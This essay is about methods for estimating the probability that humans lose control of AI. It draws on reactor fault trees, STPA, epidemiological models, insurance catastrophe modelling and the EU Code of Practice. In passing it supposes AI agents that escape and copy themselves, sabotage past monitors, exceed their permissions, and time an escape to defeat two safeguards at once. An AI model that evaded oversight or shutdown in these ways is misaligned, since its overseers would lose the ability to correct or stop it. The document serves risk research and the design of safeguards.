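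Climate researchers still have a much better start than AI researchers. They can estimate the chance of 4°C of warming for a given amount of emissions, using a theory that has passed tests it could have failed. Small amounts of warming follow the same laws as large ones, so researchers can use the first degree to test their predictions about the third. They can also study the past. Kemp and colleagues note that climate change played a role in all five great mass extinctions. AI researchers have no theory that predicts what aims a given training method will produce, and nobody knows whether the misbehavior of today's agents can be used to test predictions about a takeover.

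AI researchers have one advantage over climate scientists, which is that they can repeat experiments on the actual system they are studying. There is only one Earth, and nobody can warm it repeatedly to measure how often something breaks. The team that replayed Mythos 5's attack could restart the same AI system from the same moment as often as it liked, and change one sentence at a time.

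## What a credible model of loss of control would need to show

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US government wanted to know how likely a reactor was to melt down and kill large numbers of people, which had never happened. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years on the question, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, this was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

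Rasmussen's team had no record of reactor disasters, so it worked from records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, it estimated that an accident killing a thousand people was about as unlikely as a meteor strike killing as many.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also found the summary misleading, though it thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had rated small leaks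 and human error as more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. After the accident, regulators took up the method in earnest, and other industries developed it further.

By the end of 2011, at least five power reactors had melted down worldwide in roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, several times the study's figure. The comparison is loose because the study covered only American designs. But three of the five melted down after the same tsunami, and multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as if they were independent gives too low a figure when they share a cause.

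The precedent is partly encouraging for people who want to model loss of control, because it shows that a model can identify the dangerous paths correctly even if its main estimate is badly wrong. But Rasmussen's team knew what every part of a reactor was for and could list most of the ways it might break. Nobody can do that for an AI system that works on almost any task.

### Ten requirements

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues find that work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative. The scenarios have become more sophisticated, but there are few methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing them. The paper deals mainly with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons and covers only some parts of loss of control, but most of its advice applies to loss of control more broadly. That advice and the practice of other fields suggest ten requirements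 for a credible model.

| Requirement | What it means for loss of control | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome and deadline | An event that outsiders could recognise | Yes |
| Causal path | Every step from an AI's behaviour to lasting loss, including human responses | In outline |
| Sources for inputs | A measurement, a record or a panel of specialists behind each number | Measurements only for the early steps |
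| Dependence | An account of which failures happen together | For technical safeguards |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes to the structure as well as to the numbers | Yes |
| Tested components | Comparison of single steps with new data | For the early steps |
| Advance predictions | Published forecasts of smaller incidents | Yes |
| Several models | Teams that do not share the same assumptions | Yes, but few people are doing it |
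| Open code | Enough for a stranger to rerun the model | Yes, apart from some security details |
| Review | Examination by people who can reject the model | At journals; elsewhere only in part |

### An outcome with a deadline

To score a forecast of "loss of control", we need to know what would count as one. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under a literal reading, a company loses that ability as soon as it publishes a model for anyone to download, although whoever runs a copy can still switch that copy off. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that AI systems be outside anyone's control, with no clear path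 to regaining it. This is closer to what people fear, but "no clear path" is itself a forecast, so two people watching the same event could disagree for years about whether it meets the definition.

It would be easier to check how long a loss of control lasts. A modeller could estimate the probability that, before the end of 2036, AI systems run for a full year on at least 1% of the world's AI chips while the chips' owners and their governments try to shut the systems down. The 1% and one-year thresholds are arbitrary, but anyone can change them.

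A model of gradual loss of control needs a different outcome. One candidate is that a large country's government tries to take an essential function, such as paying pensions, back from AI and gives up because no people or older systems can do the work any more. This is a better outcome to use than the amount of work AI does, since people can delegate a great deal of work and still be able to take it back.

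A credible model would need to specify a deadline as well as the event. A 10% chance of loss of control by the end of 2036 implies an average annual risk of about 1% from now until then, while the same chance by the end of 2100 implies about 0.14%.

### A path with people in it

A pathway diagram is the simplest way to set out the steps between an AI's abilities and the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws one for sudden and one for gradual loss of control. In the sudden case, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity goes extinct. Chin took these steps from a work of fiction, and explains that people worried about this scenario seldom describe the physical steps because they expect catastrophe by default once a superintelligence exists. In the gradual case, AI spreads through the economy and displaces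 workers, who can no longer afford what they need to live.

The diagrams are useful for seeing where someone could intervene. The opportunities come mostly before anyone builds the system in the sudden case and mostly afterwards in the gradual one, such as making sure that people still have an income. The diagrams contain no probabilities. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss, the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, also lacks the step that would make a loss of control last. Automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, but prices rebounded within half an hour.

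System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is better at finding steps that nobody had thought of. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback they get. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions and their causes. Suppose a supervisor can pause an AI agent and follows its work through a log. The pause might never come, come when stopping does harm, come too late, or end too soon. This could happen without any broken part, because the log leaves things out, the supervisor has learned to trust the agent, or the command doesn't reach every copy of the agent.

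Barrett and colleagues test this on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. So far their framework covers only simple control systems. It doesn't fully deal with groups of agents or with AI that changes its own training, and it doesn't address alignment at all. They say it is an open question whether the framework can be used for AI with human-level general intelligence or beyond. STPA gives no probabilities, so a modeller would use it to map the path to loss of control and another method to estimate how likely that path is.

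The human response is harder to include. According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk models are snapshots that assume a likely line of attack and a fixed defence, whereas real defenders adapt. Epidemiology offers a simple way to include this response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent escapes and each running copy starts an average of 1.2 new copies before people find it and shut it down. If the number varies between copies according to a Poisson distribution, the outbreak dies out by chance 69% of the time and keeps growing the other 31%. If defenders find copies a third sooner and the average falls to 0.8, every outbreak dies out, after an average of five copies in total.

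Researchers could time how fast agents copy themselves in a sealed network and how fast security teams find them. In a model built on these two measurements, the estimated risk changes when people respond better, which it doesn't in Carlsmith's chain of premises. But the model covers only part of the path to loss of control, and can't show whether a growing number of copies would make people lose control of anything important.

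### Where the numbers come from

Jackson and colleagues sort the possible inputs into experiments, records of past incidents, and expert judgement. Experiments such as benchmarks can show that an AI has some ability, but not how often anyone will use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records often omit what part AI played. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without any experiments or incidents to draw on. Some modellers now use language models in place of experts, which is inexpensive but somewhat circular when the subject is the danger from language models.

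Modellers can at least combine the sources openly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a judgement and update it as results come in. Suppose specialists think a monitor misses half of all sabotage attempts, and the modeller gives their opinion the same weight as four trials with two misses. Testers then make 36 attempts, and the monitor misses three. The updated estimate is (2 + 3)/(4 + 36), or 12.5%, which mostly reflects the tests. There are no trials of the last steps of a takeover, so the estimate for those steps is still the opinion the modeller started with. A credible model would clearly label estimates that rest only on opinion. It would also not use estimates of the final catastrophe to set the probabilities of the steps before it, as was done in the preprint with the 12.8% estimate.

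*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from insurance for estimating the risk of events that have no record. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, although no such attack has happened. The paper proposes that one team write equally detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Keeping the teams separate makes sense because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing will struggle to judge how likely it is.

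The expected loss per year is the frequency multiplied by the average loss. An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $400 billion adds $2 billion a year, which an analyst who considers only past events would leave out. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst underestimates the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates. If the underwriters exaggerate, the analyst may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of imagined losses are not checked against real ones, but they optimistically assume in their model that the errors average out to zero.

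The method suits large but bounded disasters better than permanent ones. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, points out that insurers' methods work well for harms that can be measured in money but can miss those that arise when several risks interact. An average yearly loss also means little for a disaster from which people never recover.

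### Failures that come together

Most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although tools for modelling dependence already exist. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A copula is a function that specifies how several uncertain quantities vary together. Both require additional estimates. In a Bayesian network, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations, so modellers have good reason to keep the number of variables small. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as an attack that changes the defence, which then changes the attack.

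Testers could check whether technical safeguards fail independently by counting how often they fail together. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts to get past a monitor and a network block. The monitor misses 100 and the block fails in 50. If the failures were independent, about five attempts would beat both. If 40 do, a model that multiplies the two rates understates the chance of both failing by a factor of eight. An AI company could run this test today on its own systems. The measured rate might still be too low, because an AI trying to escape could wait for an opportunity to beat both defences.

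Sensitivity analysis is easy by comparison. If a large change in an input barely changes the answer, an error in that input doesn't matter much, and researchers can focus on the others. But modellers usually vary only the numbers, and the model's structure has often mattered more. The choice of gate that Barrett and Baum left undecided could move a probability from 6% to 94%, and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time determined the date on which the AI 2027 curve reached infinity. A modeller can rerun a program with a different gate or curve in an afternoon.

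### Testing what can be tested

Actuaries check a flood model against records of floods, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can't be shown to be valid until it has been compared with outcomes, yet its purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. The workshop didn't resolve this problem. One partial answer was to test parts of the model, for instance with trials that measure how much an AI helps novice hackers. The modeller writes down an estimate before seeing a trial's result, then adds the result to the model.

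For loss of control, researchers could measure how often agents exceed their permissions, how often monitors notice, and how long containment takes. Song and colleagues suggest trying to quantify the chance of success for each of the most promising methods of controlling AI. A modeller can also run a hindcast, as climate scientists do, by using data up to one summer to predict the following autumn's incidents.

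Predictions made in advance are more convincing because nobody can tune a model to data that don't exist yet. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends models that also predict smaller, more common disasters. Suppose a pessimistic model predicts eight serious incidents next year in which an agent evades its operators, and an optimistic model predicts two. If seven happen and incidents are independent, that result is about 40 times as probable under the pessimistic model. Someone who had considered the two models equally likely should now give the pessimistic one a probability of about 98%.

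The test would be unreliable if companies didn't report their incidents. Workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. Small incidents may also reveal little about large ones. The damage curves of Nordhaus and Weitzman agree at 2°C of warming and differ enormously at 6°C, and two models of AI could likewise agree about next year's incidents but not about a takeover. The behavioural score that Huang and colleagues tested on simulated failures has the same limitation, since those results may not extend to a catastrophe. Good predictions about incidents would still justify more trust in the part of a model that covers smaller failures, and no model has that support now.

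### When the model itself may be wrong

Suppose a model passes many of these tests and gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control. That is the chance if the model is sound. Ord and colleagues add the case in which it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. If there is a 5% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is 2% if it is, the total is

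0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. More than nine tenths of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the modeller refined the calculation and got 1 in 100,000 instead, the total would only fall to about 1 in 990.

Their main example is particle physics. Before an American collider started up, physicists calculated that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The physicists had relied on the fact that natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth, but nobody would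 be around to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap and still found a tiny risk. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the activity is dangerous, which is why the second probability in the formula matters so much.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. For models of AI catastrophe, even a 5% rate of flawed arguments looks too low. The 2026 bowtie, Jones's spending model, Growiec and Prettner's article and the AI 2027 timeline model all contained mistakes that changed important results.

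A model's background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something that matters, or its calculation may be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one form of lithium out of their model, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In work on AI, Turner's later objection to his own theorem was about the theory of what rewards do. Barrett and Baum's undecided gate is a problem with the model, and the AI 2027 bug was in the calculation, which is the only kind of mistake that rerunning the code catches.

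The correction can also lower an estimate. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the 12.8% preprint is fundamentally flawed would get a total of 6.9% if they would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 21.4% if they would otherwise put it at 30%. In the example that began at 1 in 10,000, a sceptic who replaces the 2% with 1 in 100,000 gets a total of about 1 in 10,500, slightly less than the model's own figure. The formula moves every estimate towards what a person would believe without the model, and the less reliable the model, the further the estimate moves. So it can't settle a dispute between Cowen and Yudkowsky, although it would make each of them state the risk they would assume without the model.

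### Several models, and people who can say no

Physicists gave three arguments, in sequence, that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Small black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If they can lose it, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. If three independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, all three fail once in 8,000 cases. But if they also share an assumption that has a 1% chance of being wrong, all three fail about once in 100.

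Most participants in the 2026 workshop also expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues mention combining models as weather forecasters do, by weighting each one according to its past success. Models of loss of control have no past success to measure, so the weights would be guesses. It would be more useful to find out why the models differ.

Independent models are also hard to produce. Barrett and Baum took the structure of their fault tree largely from Bostrom, and the 2026 bowtie model took many of its numbers from surveys of researchers who had probably been influenced by the same arguments. A funder could pay three teams that have never worked on AI risk, for example from epidemiology, finance and military planning, to model the same outcome without seeing one another's work.

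Other people then need to be able to rerun the models. Workshop participants worried that publishing too much detail could help attackers, so they preferred to share a model's main insights widely and keep detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of the structure for trusted technical bodies. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of ways to defeat a company's monitor, but it should be the exception. Critics found several of the mistakes in existing models only because they had all the inputs. A modeller could publish the complete program and replace the few sensitive values with made-up ones.

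Finally, reviewers must be able to reject the model. Lewis's group was able to do this, and the Commission acted on its findings. Jackson and colleagues argue that no organisation should both help a company with its model and audit that model later, and they suggest studying whether to assign reviewers at random. They also consider an equivalent of the IPCC, but expect AI companies and governments to press it for reassuring estimates. Ord and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement, in which a second team tries to demonstrate the danger and the two teams take turns criticising each other.

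### What Europe already requires

AI companies have some reason to model loss of control. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company following the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, it has to develop scenarios, test the AI, model and estimate the risk, and continue monitoring after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, it must also set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, use them to decide whether to go ahead, and report to the EU's AI Office before putting the AI on the market.

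The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to comply with the Act another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, and its powers include recalling a model. In principle, then, the Commission can now reject a company's risk assessment.

A flowchart could satisfy the duty to model risk, because the underlying definition, quoted by Chin, describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Estimating the risk is a separate step. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. The Code also applies to each company separately. If people lose control gradually because thousands of organisations rely on many different AI systems, each provider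 could truthfully report that its own model added very little to the risk.

One provision comes close to requiring advance predictions. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a rule that companies must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than their current models, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. If companies published these estimates, outsiders could score them within a year or two. But the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

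### Good enough for which decision?

Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, not whether it is correct. Newton's mechanics is wrong in detail but adequate for most purposes. A climate model that gets only the global temperature right is adequate for some decisions but useless for planning one region's water supply. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that a model can be good enough to rank safeguards but not good enough to set a limit on risk.

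Suppose a government can fund only one of two policies. Better monitoring would halve the risk of sudden loss of control, and a rule that keeps trained people in essential jobs would cut the risk of gradual loss by 30%. If sudden loss makes up a share s of the total risk, monitoring is the better choice when 0.5s > 0.3(1 − s), or when s is above 37.5%. The government needs to know whether sudden loss exceeds that share and how well each policy works, but it doesn't need to know whether the total risk is 10% or 0.01%.

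The total does matter when a government decides whether either policy is worth its cost, or whether to allow a new AI system at all. The likely direction of the model's error also matters for these decisions. No list of scenarios is complete, so participants in the workshop thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds. If a regulator will accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, a well-supported lower bound of 1 in 1,000 is enough to refuse permission. But a lower bound of 1 in 50,000 doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, because scenarios that nobody modelled could add any amount to it.
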